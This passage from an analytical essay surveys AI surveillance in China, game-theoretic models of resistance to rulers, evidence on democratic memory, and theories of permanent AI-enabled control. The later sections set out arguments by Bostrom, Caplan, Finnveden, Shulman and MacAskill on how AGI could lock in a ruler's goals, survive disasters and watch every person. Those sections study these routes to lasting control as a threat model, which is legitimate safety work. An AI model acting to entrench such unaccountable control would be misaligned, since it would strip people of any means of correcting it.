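AI surveillance raises a different problem because the government is the customer. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether facial-recognition AI helps China's rulers keep control, and whether the government's purchases help the AI industry.

The researchers linked 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of world news, to government purchasing records and 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its normal variation, police and other security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest.

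Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for technology. To address this, Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the variation in unrest that came from local weather combined with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. Weather affects whether people protest, but officials can't control it. The estimated effect on purchases was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38. Weather might influence purchases in some other way, but weather alone did not predict them.

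Security agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Agencies that had acquired more AI later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is modest evidence for the third step of the argument about AI, that rulers come to need other people less.

Officials buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of places with more and less of it would not show whether it reduced later protest. The researchers instead studied weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it had a smaller effect where security agencies had already built up more AI. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the surveillance itself mattered and not just local wealth or technical skill.

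The suppliers benefited as well. Beraja and colleagues studied each firm's first security contract from a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Within two years of that contract, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some of the growth was in commercial software. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts suffered no detectable harm. The contracts probably helped partly by giving firms access to government data, which they could also use to develop commercial products.

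These findings complicate the second step of the argument, in which a few actors control the best AI. About 1,095 firms had at least one security contract, so the government did not depend on one dominant supplier. Competition among AI companies does little to protect the public if they all sell to the same state.

Beraja and colleagues infer the political motive from the timing of the contracts, and they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Most of the new software consisted of small advances. The unrest data come from news reports in a country with censorship, although the researchers found similar levels in Radio Free Asia's reports. A drop in protests doesn't mean that people have fewer grievances. Because the study covers only one country and one kind of AI, it can't show whether courts or elections would have limited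 the same technology elsewhere.

### When intervention came, and what delay cost

Winner thought people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. The Bell decree partly supports him. The transistor, invented at Bell Labs in 1947, was still new when the decree made its patents free to license. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the antitrust suit with helping the independent semiconductor industry get started. But Bell already controlled the buyers of telephone equipment, so the same licences came too late to bring competitors into that market.

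The government asked for a structural remedy in 1949 and got one 35 years later, in 1984. Multiplying 1,000 patents by 35 would not measure the loss from this delay, because much of the technology that newcomers used in the 1980s did not exist in the 1950s. Bell Labs also invented the laser and the Unix operating system in the meantime. But its important patents did not decline after the break-up, so research of this quality probably did not require a monopoly.

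Acting early isn't enough if enforcement later weakens. The Kingsbury Commitment slowed Bell's purchases of independent lines for about three years, until officials began letting it buy them if it sold an equal number.

Delay can also make a case harder to prove. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) notes that the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020 for buying up rivals to suppress competition. New competitors such as TikTok had grown large by November 2025, when a federal judge ruled against the commission because it had not shown that the company still held a monopoly.

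In China, security agencies buy more AI after unrest, and the AI they have accumulated dampens later protests, so people who wait to resist surveillance face more of it. Beraja and colleagues' data cover purchases but not removals, so the data can't show whether any local government has given up such a system.

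## Shared memory as a check on rulers, 1997–2025

Resisting a new form of control is usually easier early than late, but it is dangerous to do alone. Those who think shared memory can prevent capture believe it helps people resist early and together. Economists and political scientists have formally modeled parts of this claim and tested others with surveys, experiments and election results.

### Robbing one group at a time

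Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, asked why rulers would respect citizens' rights when no higher power can force them to. He argued that they do so only when it is in their interest, as it is when citizens would unite against a ruler who violated those rights.

A ruler can often keep citizens from uniting. In Weingast's model, the ruler faces two groups and fails only if both resist, so he can take property from one and share some of it with the other. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, call this divide-and-conquer. If the groups face the ruler only once, a selfish group that gets a share will always stand by. The victims know this, so they don't resist either, because resisting alone would fail and leave them even worse off.

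The outcome can change if the same two groups face the ruler repeatedly. Each group can then resist any transgression, whoever the victim is, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever fails to resist, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both from then on. When both groups follow this rule and care enough about the future, the ruler does best to leave them alone. But the same payoffs also allow a stable outcome in which he robs one group forever and the other lets him. Which outcome occurs depends on what the groups expect of each other.

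The rule works only if the groups agree on what counts as a transgression. Weingast thought they would rarely agree on their own, because groups differ in wealth and interests and so want different limits on the state. A written constitution or a pact between leaders can help by setting out the limits in advance.

His main historical case is England in the late seventeenth century. Charles II, with Tory support, moved against the Whigs, who wanted to limit the crown. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 the two parties joined to replace James, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed the royal acts they would no longer accept. Both parties had recently suffered, so they needed little persuading. The Declaration preserved their agreement for people who had not lived through those years.

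In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) apply similar reasoning to law in general, which they treat partly as a way for ordinary people to coordinate when they punish wrongdoing. Such coordination seems hard to sustain. In a paper that PolicyEd presents, Mittal and Weingast cite research showing that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years.

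### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a ruler can rob either of two groups. A group gets 8 units in each round he leaves it alone and 2 in each round he robs it. He has just robbed the first group, and the second must decide whether to help. A group that resists loses 1 unit, and the ruler falls only if both groups resist. If resistance fails, or if the second group stands by, he will rob the second group in every later round.

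Let p be the chance that the other group joins in. Let d be the discount factor, the weight the group gives to the next round compared with the present one. At d = 0.5, a unit in the next round is worth half a unit now, and a unit in the round after that is worth a quarter.

If the ruler falls, the group gains 6 units in every later round. Those gains are worth 6d + 6d² + 6d³ and so on, which adds up to 6d/(1−d). The group obtains them with probability p but pays the cost of 1 for certain. Resisting therefore pays if

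p × 6d/(1−d) > 1, which is the same as p > (1−d)/(6d).

At d = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.17, so the group should resist even if it thinks the other will probably stay at home. At d = 0.2 the threshold rises to about 0.67. People struggling to get through the month or expecting to leave the country may give the future this little weight, and they need far more assurance that others will join them.

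Shared memory raises p because, if both groups know what happened to bystanders in the past and each knows that the other knows, each has more reason to expect help. Memory also supports the example's assumption that a group that stands by will eventually be robbed. A selfish group that expects the ruler to take only its neighbour's property has no reason to resist, however likely the neighbour is to fight.

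A bribe makes resistance harder still. Suppose the ruler gives the bystander group 1 unit of what he has taken, which the group loses if he falls. At d = 0.5 the threshold rises only from 0.17 to 0.2, but at d = 0.2 the group would stand by even if it were certain of help. This fits Cason and Mui's calculation that, with such a bribe, Weingast's rule works only if d is above one quarter.

### Why private knowledge is not enough

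In Weingast's model, everyone sees what the ruler does. Fearon dropped this assumption in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006). In his model, the ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens and keeps what is left. Citizens lose something by protesting, and the ruler falls only if enough of them protest.

Citizens who can see what everyone receives can hold the ruler to a fair division, though they may fail to. Fearon shows that the ruler keeps everything when each citizen sees only their own share and small protests go unnoticed. A citizen who receives nothing cannot tell whether others also received nothing, and so cannot tell whether anyone else is about to protest. As a result, everyone might have a grievance without anyone acting on it.

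Fearon used this result to explain why democracies need elections if citizens can control a ruler by threatening to revolt. He argued that the threat works only when people have a public signal, which an election on a fixed date provides. If a ruler cancels it, everyone can see that and knows that others can see it too. Election results also combine what millions of people know separately about how the government has treated them.

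The Philippine election of February 1986 fits this account fairly well. Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory after a count that many Filipinos believed was fraudulent. Huge crowds gathered in Manila, part of the army changed sides, and Marcos fled within three weeks of the vote. Soldiers had to guess what other soldiers would do, as in any coup, so the public signal probably mattered inside the army as well as on the streets.

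In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe applied the idea of common knowledge to public ceremonies. He argued that they pass on a message and also let everyone present see that the others have received it. His examples include royal processions and the festivals of the French Revolution. He also found that when people prefer to buy a product if others do, as with a new type of computer, its advertisers favour programmes with very large audiences and pay more per viewer to reach them.

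On this reasoning, a million people who each read a book about a past dictatorship do not necessarily have a shared memory of it. They might form one by marking a day of remembrance together. But rulers can stage ceremonies too, and a parade that convinces each person that the others are loyal would lower p.

### Memories that discourage cooperation

Shared memory can also keep people from acting. *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) models a society in which each person deals with someone from the previous generation and someone from the next. A person benefits from cooperating only if the other person does too. People have private, imperfect information about the past, but everyone sees certain acts, and these shape what people expect.

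In a society that looks back far enough, history completely determines whether people cooperate. This helps if people remember that others once stood up for them. But if they remember betrayal, each generation expects to be betrayed again and refuses to cooperate, which confirms the expectation. So even an accurate memory of past capture could lead people to conclude that resistance is hopeless.

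Acemoglu and Jackson argue that a prominent person, whose acts all later generations will see, can lead a society out of low cooperation by cooperating when others would not, which changes what people expect. But the change may not last. In the 2011 version of their paper, they describe a pattern of reversion, in which a society not wholly governed by its history drifts back from high cooperation towards lower levels, or from low towards higher. This would give societies a reason to repeat commemorations instead of relying on one heroic example.

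### The model in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested Weingast's game on 378 students at one university in the United States and one in Australia, and compared some of the results with those of 144 participants in an earlier study. One person in each group of three was the leader, who could take money from one or both of the others. The instructions used neutral labels and didn't mention rulers or robbery. After each round, all three saw what everyone had chosen and earned, and they wrote the choices on a record sheet.

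In the first ten rounds, when leaders tried to take from both players, the players defeated them 69% of the time. Leaders soon learned to divide the players, and after those rounds 95.5% of transgressions were against only one of them.

Leaders chose divide-and-conquer less often when they played repeatedly with the same people than in one-off meetings, but they still chose it at least half the time. So an accurate record that everyone in the group had seen was not enough to stop them.

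One reason is that the leaders could use the record too. In nine of the games that lasted eight rounds and ended with persistent robbery, the bystander had resisted alone in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader made that bystander the next victim. When Cason and Mui then reshuffled the players' labels every round, so that leaders could no longer tell who had resisted, bystanders resisted significantly more often. A record of what rulers did may help a society resist them, but people resist less when rulers can identify who resisted before.

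Communication helped more than repetition alone. In some sessions, each of the two players could privately send the other a non-binding message about whether they intended to resist. These messages reduced divide-and-conquer substantially and coordinated resistance better than the history of past resistance did. The bystander's message mattered most, because the victim's interest in resisting was already obvious. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found similar rates of resistance when small groups made every decision instead of individuals.

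Nobody in these sessions risked prison, and most participants in the American sessions earned between $25 and $40. Participants had no national history to draw on. Still, the conditions favoured memory in some ways, because the record was true and nobody could dispute who had taken the money.

### Experience of successful democracy

*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest body of evidence on real political experience. It uses surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries between 1981 and 2018. Respondents said, for instance, whether army rule or a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good.

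The researchers compared age groups within countries, and the same age groups across countries and survey years. In Spain, for example, someone who was fifty when Franco died has spent a smaller share of life under democracy than someone who was ten. Comparing democratic countries with autocratic ones would not separate the effect of democracy from the countries' other differences.

Ten more years of life under democracy raised support for it by about 4% of a standard deviation. This is small for an individual but amounts to more than half the difference in average support between the United States and Argentina. Almost all the effect came from successful democracies, meaning those with economic growth, peace, little corruption and good public services. Ten years in an economically successful democracy raised support by 4% to 8% of a standard deviation, while years in an unsuccessful one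 had no significant effect.

Acemoglu and colleagues considered whether wider social change had produced both democracy and democratic opinions. If so, that change should probably have affected other attitudes too, but exposure to democracy had no significant effect on views about family or neighbours. The pattern also held among immigrants, whose experience of democracy depended on the country they had left and their age when they left.

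These findings support the view that people learn from how institutions perform, but give less support to the idea that societies pass the lesson on. A country's experience of democracy before a person was born had no significant effect on that person's support for democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues ran this comparison to rule out other explanations, but it also suggests that personal experience affects support much more than inherited memory does. This average across many countries could hide a few that teach their past unusually well.

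Whether such support protects democracy is less certain. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, when the economy did badly, democracies with more public support had fewer coups and less instability. They describe these results as suggestive correlations.

### Museums and memorial stones

Museums and memorials are meant to give people a memory of events they did not live through. *Do transitional justice museums persuade visitors?* (Balcells, Palanza and Voytas, 2020) tested one of them, the Museum of Memory and Human Rights in Santiago. The museum documents the killings, torture and disappearances under General Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990.

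The researchers randomly assigned 502 university students who had never visited the museum to spend an hour there or to join a control group that only filled in a survey. Of these, 143 turned up for the museum group and 126 for the control group. The students did not know their assignment until they arrived, so the drop-outs probably did not bias the comparison much.

Support for military government was 11% lower after a visit, and 17% lower among students on the political right. Satisfaction with democracy rose by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and visitors were more willing to compensate victims. They were also more willing to pardon perpetrators, even though the exhibits show the abuses in graphic detail, which suggests that they weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Students on the right were more likely to call the museum biased, but their attitudes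 generally moved in the same direction.

Only 18 of the visitors, about 13%, said the information was new to them. Visitors reported more fear, disgust and guilt than the control group, so the museum seems to have worked mainly through emotion. The effects became weaker and less certain after a week, and only 131 students answered the last survey six months later. Balcells and colleagues had asked participants not to discuss the visit. That made their answers more independent, but it also means we can learn little from the experiment about common knowledge.

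Visitors' trust in the Catholic Church also rose by 0.18 points. The museum devotes considerable space to a church organisation that helped victims of the regime, so the curators' choices probably influenced which institutions visitors trusted. A government could use the same method to celebrate its soldiers.

In Germany the sculptor Gunter Demnig commemorates victims of the Nazis by setting small brass plaques in the pavement outside their last freely chosen homes. Turkoglu, Ditlmann and Firestone (2023), in *Commemorating local victims of past atrocities and far-right support over time*, studied these "stumbling stones" in Berlin. They compared changes in the vote across elections between 2013 and 2021 in small areas where new stones appeared with changes elsewhere. The far-right share fell by about one percentage point at the next election after new stones appeared.

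This study measured votes, whereas the Chilean experiment relied on what people said. The stones are also in public view, so residents know that their neighbours pass them too. But relatives and local residents usually request the stones, and an area where people start requesting them may already be changing, for example because younger or more left-wing residents are moving in. The comparison cannot completely rule this out. The effect is also modest beside national trends. Alternative for Germany, the main far-right party, doubled its share of the vote to about 21% between the 2021 and 2025 federal elections. It rose despite decades of remembrance, though it might have done even better without such memorials.

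### When the state writes the record

Governments can use schools to change what a generation believes about politics. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, studied new politics textbooks that Chinese high schools introduced between 2004 and 2010. Provinces adopted them in different years, so students of almost the same age had learned from different books. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had used the old textbooks with those who had used the new ones.

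Students taught from the new books trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. Evidence that their behaviour changed was mixed. One might expect able students at a leading university, as these were, to question a textbook. The books taught politics rather than history, but a government that can change pupils' views of how institutions work can presumably also influence what they believe about the past.

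Removing censorship does not automatically correct such beliefs. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, many of whom received a free tool for bypassing the state's internet controls. Nearly half of these students never activated it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

For four months the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news by rewarding correct answers to quizzes on it. These students kept reading after the rewards stopped, so the lack of interest was not permanent. They learned about events that the state had censored, trusted the government less and changed some of their plans.

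However, students passed on little of what they learned, even to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship in China could survive even if many more people had uncensored access, because few would look for political news and those who did would spread it slowly. In Fearon's terms, a student who has read about a censored protest has private knowledge. They cannot assume that others know about it, let alone that others would act.

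### Nostalgia for dictatorship

People can still disagree about a former ruler when accurate records are widely available. By 2015 Chile had held two truth commissions, put military officers on trial and opened its museum. In a poll that year, cited by Balcells and colleagues, one in five Chileans had a positive view of Pinochet. Some credit him with economic growth or with preventing a communist takeover. They may know about the killings but weigh them differently or blame the left for the crisis that preceded the coup.

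José Antonio Kast, who has defended parts of Pinochet's record, won about 8% of the presidential vote in 2017 and was elected president in December 2025. His views on Pinochet did not disqualify him, though many of his voters probably cared little about the 1970s, since crime and immigration dominated his campaign.

In the Philippines, Marcos's son won the presidency in 2022 with almost 59% of the vote. Many of his voters were small children in 1986 or were born later. Some had grown up with family stories or online videos that presented the dictatorship as a golden age, and others were disappointed by the governments that followed it.

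Acemoglu and colleagues found little evidence that living under a successful autocracy makes people favour autocratic government. Their surveys did not ask about particular dictators, but the finding is a reason to doubt that such nostalgia comes simply from good experiences of autocracy. Disappointment with democracy, or ignorance among people who never lived under the old regime, may explain more of it.

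### What memory needs in order to restrain a ruler

Memory on its own can change what people want and how some of them vote. In a close election, a shift of one percentage point may be enough to remove a government, if the government accepts the result. To restrain a ruler who would not accept defeat, people also need a truthful record outside his control, agreement about causes, and a way to act on what they know.

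Courts, archives and newspapers can preserve evidence that a government would rather see disappear, but the Chinese experiment shows that people may ignore evidence even when they can get it. People now consult AI systems about the past, so the companies that train those systems may gain some of the influence that textbook authors have.

Getting people to agree on the causes of past violence is harder than listing the events. *Remembering the Violent Past in Ethnically Divided Societies* (Balcells, Purdue and Voytas, 2024) studied an Ulster Museum exhibition in Belfast about the conflict in Northern Ireland, where communities still dispute who was to blame. According to PoliSciData's *How a Northern Ireland Museum Evokes Emotion Without Changing Minds*, the study had nearly 1,400 participants, and the exhibition stirred their emotions but did not change their views. In Chile, one regime had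 committed most of the abuses, which probably made it easier to draw a common lesson. Where each community remembers the other as the aggressor, one may approve when a ruler attacks the other.

People also need some way to punish a ruler for what he does. Roger Myerson, in *The Autocratic Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), derived one from the ruler's need for supporters. A contender for power promises rewards to his supporters, but once he wins he is tempted to withhold them. Supporters who foresee this will not do much for him. He can recruit more of them by letting them form a court, a body that could bring him down if he cheated any of its members. The court's memory of his promises restrains him because he would lose power without its members, so it protects only the people he needs. Advocates of the capture argument expect advanced AI to reduce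 the number of people a ruler needs.

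## Theories of permanent control, 2006–2025

Every ruler so far has eventually died or lost power, and successors have rarely wanted exactly the same things. Some writers believe advanced technology could end this pattern by letting the people who hold power at a certain moment, or their values, shape society for thousands or even millions of years. These writers focus mainly on how a group could keep control, and less on how it might gain it.

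### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The Atomic Development Authority that American officials designed in 1946 would have fallen far short of this, since it would have controlled uranium but not taxes or borders.

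A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a world in which everyone followed and enforced the same moral code. Bostrom had already explained in a 1998 mailing-list post that a singleton could contain many independent minds.

He did not call singletons inherently bad, because they could solve problems that rival governments may be unable to. For example, two countries in an arms race may both want to stop, but neither can trust the other to. A single authority over both could end the race. It could also keep one state from using a technological lead to seize resources from everyone else.

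A bad singleton is dangerous because nobody outside it could correct it. A badly run state loses people to emigration and falls behind its competitors, which may invade it or show its citizens that life could be better. Bostrom noted that a singleton would face none of these pressures, although a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within it. He thought a singleton might last forever if it could use surveillance and mind control to prevent every internal challenge.

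Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and regional alliances. This is weak evidence, since empires have also broken up, and the number of independent countries more than doubled in the second half of the twentieth century.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

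In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how earlier attempts at total control had failed. He called a regime totalitarian if it tried to remake human nature, using an all-embracing ideology, police terror and control of the economy. Authoritarian regimes, which demand less of people, have often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian ones did not. Nazi Germany survived for less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died.

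Caplan thought the totalitarian regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive foreign policy that might have prevented it. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concluded that totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, even though they could have continued.

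The weak point of totalitarian regimes was therefore succession. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms went further than he intended. Caplan thought such leaders had lost faith largely because freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then stop borrowing foreign ideas and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer, richer country to compare it with.

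This account rests on very few cases, and Caplan counted the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Stalin's survival shows that a regime can withstand a famine, but economic failure may still have contributed to the later reforms, since Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping both wanted to catch up with richer countries.

Caplan expected better surveillance to do little to prolong totalitarian rule. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a country in fear. The main threat came from secret sceptics inside the party, whom brain scans might expose. A government might also make people docile with drugs or genetic engineering, or delay succession by extending its leader's life.

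Longer lives might matter less than this suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing. In his lecture notes, Caplan himself points out that almost all of them have shared power in practice and risked a coup if they ignored their colleagues. Stalin and Mao were unusual in facing no serious internal threat, and an ageless ruler would have to become as secure as they were to rule indefinitely.

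Caplan, in a passage he quoted on the website Econlib (2008), estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Neither figure is very reliable, since Caplan said he was guessing and 80,000 Hours said its calculation was highly simplified.

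Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that such a government would have at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian itself, which would leave no free country. He feared that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes would persuade countries to unite. They disagree about whether the wars and arms races of a divided world are a greater risk than the loss of any outside correction in a united one.

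### Rulers, values and institutions

Rulers, values and institutions can each become permanent, or "locked in." If rulers are locked in, the same person or group stays in power. If values are locked in, whoever holds power keeps pursuing the same aims. If institutions are locked in, the same offices and rules survive even when the people in office change. For example, China's rulers and much of their ideology changed after 1976, but the Communist Party still governs.

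Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in once people who were uncertain how it would turn out in the long run have good reason to be much less uncertain. This definition is broader than one that requires people to be unable to change the arrangement they live under. A society that had thought carefully and settled its views would count as locked in even if its members remained free to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues accept this drawback because it is hard to say what people can change if somebody has designed them not to want to.

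### How AI could preserve a goal

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

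The founders would first have to record what they want. A written text leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. With AGI, the founders could also store a mind, such as a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. When a new case arose, the institution could run the stored mind and ask it.

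This assumes that the founders have a goal definite enough to record. People who want to "preserve democracy" may never have agreed on whether conscious machines should vote. The stored mind would give an answer, but after the founders died, nobody could check whether they would have given the same answer. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the match need not be perfect, since founders might still prefer a system that mostly shared their values to a long line of human successors. This reply works better for a single founder than for a coalition, whose members may have accepted a vague goal only because each interpreted it differently.

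The stored mind would then have to survive. Software can copy digital data exactly and compare the copies to correct errors. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of error, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and among five copies about once in 100,000. The same method can correct errors in calculations. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

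Errors are not always independent. A meteorite could destroy every copy in a data centre, so the institution would need copies all over the world. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity or permanently destroying civilisation this century. If that rate held, such a disaster would probably happen at least once in a million years, so the AI would have to survive events that people could not. They think it could, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and computers can run on nuclear power.

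Unforeseen shocks are harder to rule out. Identical copies have identical flaws, so an attacker who finds one flaw might exploit it everywhere. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity because a hack might do worldwide damage if power is centralised but not if it is dispersed.

A recorded goal also needs somebody to carry it out. Many regimes have fallen because soldiers or police changed sides. AGI could do their jobs, but only if its makers can align it, or get it to pursue the goal they intend. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of alignment, because the AI need not be more capable than humans, and a dominant institution could ban competing systems and spend heavily on testing its own.

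Even an aligned AI has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns could alter its goals. The institution could regularly reset its systems to earlier versions it had tested. For an important decision, it could brief several fresh copies of the original mind in different ways and compare their verdicts.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the U.S. Constitution. But by 1791 the two men already disagreed about whether the Constitution let Congress create a national bank. Madison opposed the bank, but as president in 1816 he signed a law creating another. An exact copy of Madison would preserve his views at one date, and somebody would still have to choose the date and decide what to tell him about the present.

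An institution that feared drift enough could forbid some kinds of philosophy or halt technological progress so that new cases seldom arose. Finnveden and colleagues think a stagnant society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. But a society that has stopped learning is less able to cope with a shock its founders did not foresee.

Members of the ruling group could still fight each other even if their machines were loyal. If the machines obey whoever is leader, rivals still have reason to fight over the leadership. If they obey only the goal the founders recorded, a coup achieves nothing, but the founders can no longer change that goal. A ruler who wants to stay in power permanently may therefore refuse to lock in his values.

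The remaining requirement is that no outsider can interfere. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps created by agreement among most of the world's powers. To remain dominant, it would have to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling space beyond its reach. They think it could afford to have an AI watch every person individually. In 2022, renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall. The main exception they allow is an alien civilisation, which they do not expect anyone to meet for billions of years.

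If this assumption of dominance is wrong, a country could keep its goals fixed at home only for as long as its neighbours were unable to conquer it. Holden Karnofsky, who has also argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, listed this among the weakest points of his own case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

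### From a short hold on power to a long one

MacAskill makes a broader claim about path dependence. He argues that some events this century could easily go either way and yet affect the rest of history, even if later generations could still reverse their effects. A dictator who could step down at any time but never does would have this kind of effect.

Sceptics reply that the effects of present actions fade, because almost nothing in history has lasted. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. The comparison doesn't establish that history will settle too. He is more persuasive when he lists causes of change that might disappear. Leaders die and their successors disagree with them, but technology might prevent ageing and let people choose the next generation's values. New inventions upset the existing order, but a civilisation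 that had discovered almost everything would face few of them.

A government that could design its citizens would not need to spy on them, because it would know they would never rebel. MacAskill sees a danger even without a dictator, since each generation might design the next to share its moral views, and moral progress might stop. Caplan worried less about private choices, because he expected parents to want children as varied as the parents are. That protection would fail if social pressure led most parents to choose the same values.

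MacAskill also does not assume a single dominant power. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. Officials could still compare their country with freer ones, so a regime would also have to ensure its officials' loyalty.

Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to more than a million years. If the leaders had a 95% chance of keeping power through each period, their chance of keeping it through all seventeen would be 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%.

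Even 95% is a generous assumption for the later periods. Over the first ten years, it implies a yearly risk of about 0.5%. Over the seventeenth period, which lasts 655,360 years, it implies a yearly risk of about one in 13 million. Leaders would have to halve the yearly risk with each new period, including the risk from shocks nobody had thought of.

MacAskill is not confident that such lasting effects will occur. He expects uncertainty about the value of the long-term future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, but this is his personal judgement, not the result of a model.

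### Whether a constitution that protects pluralism is a lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues do not regard all lock-in as bad. They suggest an institution might resist every change except those made through an approved process, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Some permanence may be necessary, because a society that leaves everything open to change could choose to lock in bad values.

MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already started something of this kind. Their liberal values have lasted more than two centuries in modified form, and could last far longer if the United States leads in AI and builds those values into institutions that AGI enforces. One modification was the abolition of slavery, which the original Constitution protected. An AGI enforcing the 1787 text could have allowed abolition only if it accepted amendments.

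A clause in Germany's Basic Law of 1949 goes further than the American Constitution by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy. On Finnveden and colleagues' definition, the clause would be a lock-in if it made the end of German democracy very unlikely in the long run. It is not a lock-in if the term means that people can no longer change the arrangement they live under, because the clause depends on judges, officials and voters, who could stop upholding it. It works much as Weingast described, by setting out in advance when people should resist together.

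If AGI enforced such a clause, the clause would hold even if everyone had forgotten why it mattered. It would also hold against people with good reason to change it, for instance because its drafters had left some group out of the division of power. No later majority could take away the drafters' advantage.

A single AGI that enforced pluralism worldwide would be a singleton, with no independent centre of power able to contest it. Several enforcers that answered to different governments could check one another and correct a bad definition of pluralism, but they could not guarantee that pluralism would last.

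## Whether AI moves decisions to the centre: from Hayek in 1945 to the economics of 2025

An institution that meant to rule forever would still have to run an economy or let others run it. Somebody has to decide how much steel a country makes, which factories get it, and how many loaves a bakery should have ready on a given day. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether one central authority could make such decisions well. Those who thought it couldn't pointed out that the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people. If they were right, rulers have depended on other people's knowledge as well as their labour, and AI might reduce their dependence on both.

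### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist state would have no rational way to choose between methods of production. People could still buy and sell consumer goods, but the state would own every mine, machine and factory, so nobody would trade them and they would have no meaningful prices. A planner deciding between a steel bridge and a concrete one could not tell which would use up less of what people value.

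The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that the state could set these prices itself. A planning board would start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up, until supply matched demand. By the 1960s Lange thought the board could skip this trial and error and put the equations on a computer, which would solve them "in less than a second".

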